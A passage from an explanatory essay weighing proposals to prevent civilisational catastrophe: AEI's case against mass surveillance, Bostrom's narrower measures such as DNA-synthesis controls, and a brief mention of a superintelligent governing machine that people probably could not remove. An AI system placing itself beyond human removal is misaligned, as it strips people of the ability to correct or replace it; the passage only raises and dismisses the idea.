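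AEI rejects that bargain because it doubts that surveillance would work. It points out that mass surveillance did not prevent the terrorist attacks in Boston and Paris, and argues that free societies adapt better to surprises, as when private companies developed the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. The attacks show that surveillance in the 2010s was imperfect, but they don't show how many plots it stopped or what AI could add. The pandemic is also mixed evidence, because Singapore, whose response AEI calls "deeply invasive", had one of the lowest recorded death rates among rich countries.

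The Nautilus essay briefly considers giving power to a superintelligent machine designed to govern fairly, but calls the idea fantastical. People would have to trust the machine instead of their rulers, and probably could not remove it if they were wrong to trust it.

Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may make DNA. These would put far fewer people under surveillance than worldwide policing, which would give a future tyrant less to abuse. But they work only against dangers that someone has foreseen. Vaccines, protective equipment and software patches give a government less power over its citizens than surveillance does, but none would protect a city from a nuclear bomb if anyone could build one.
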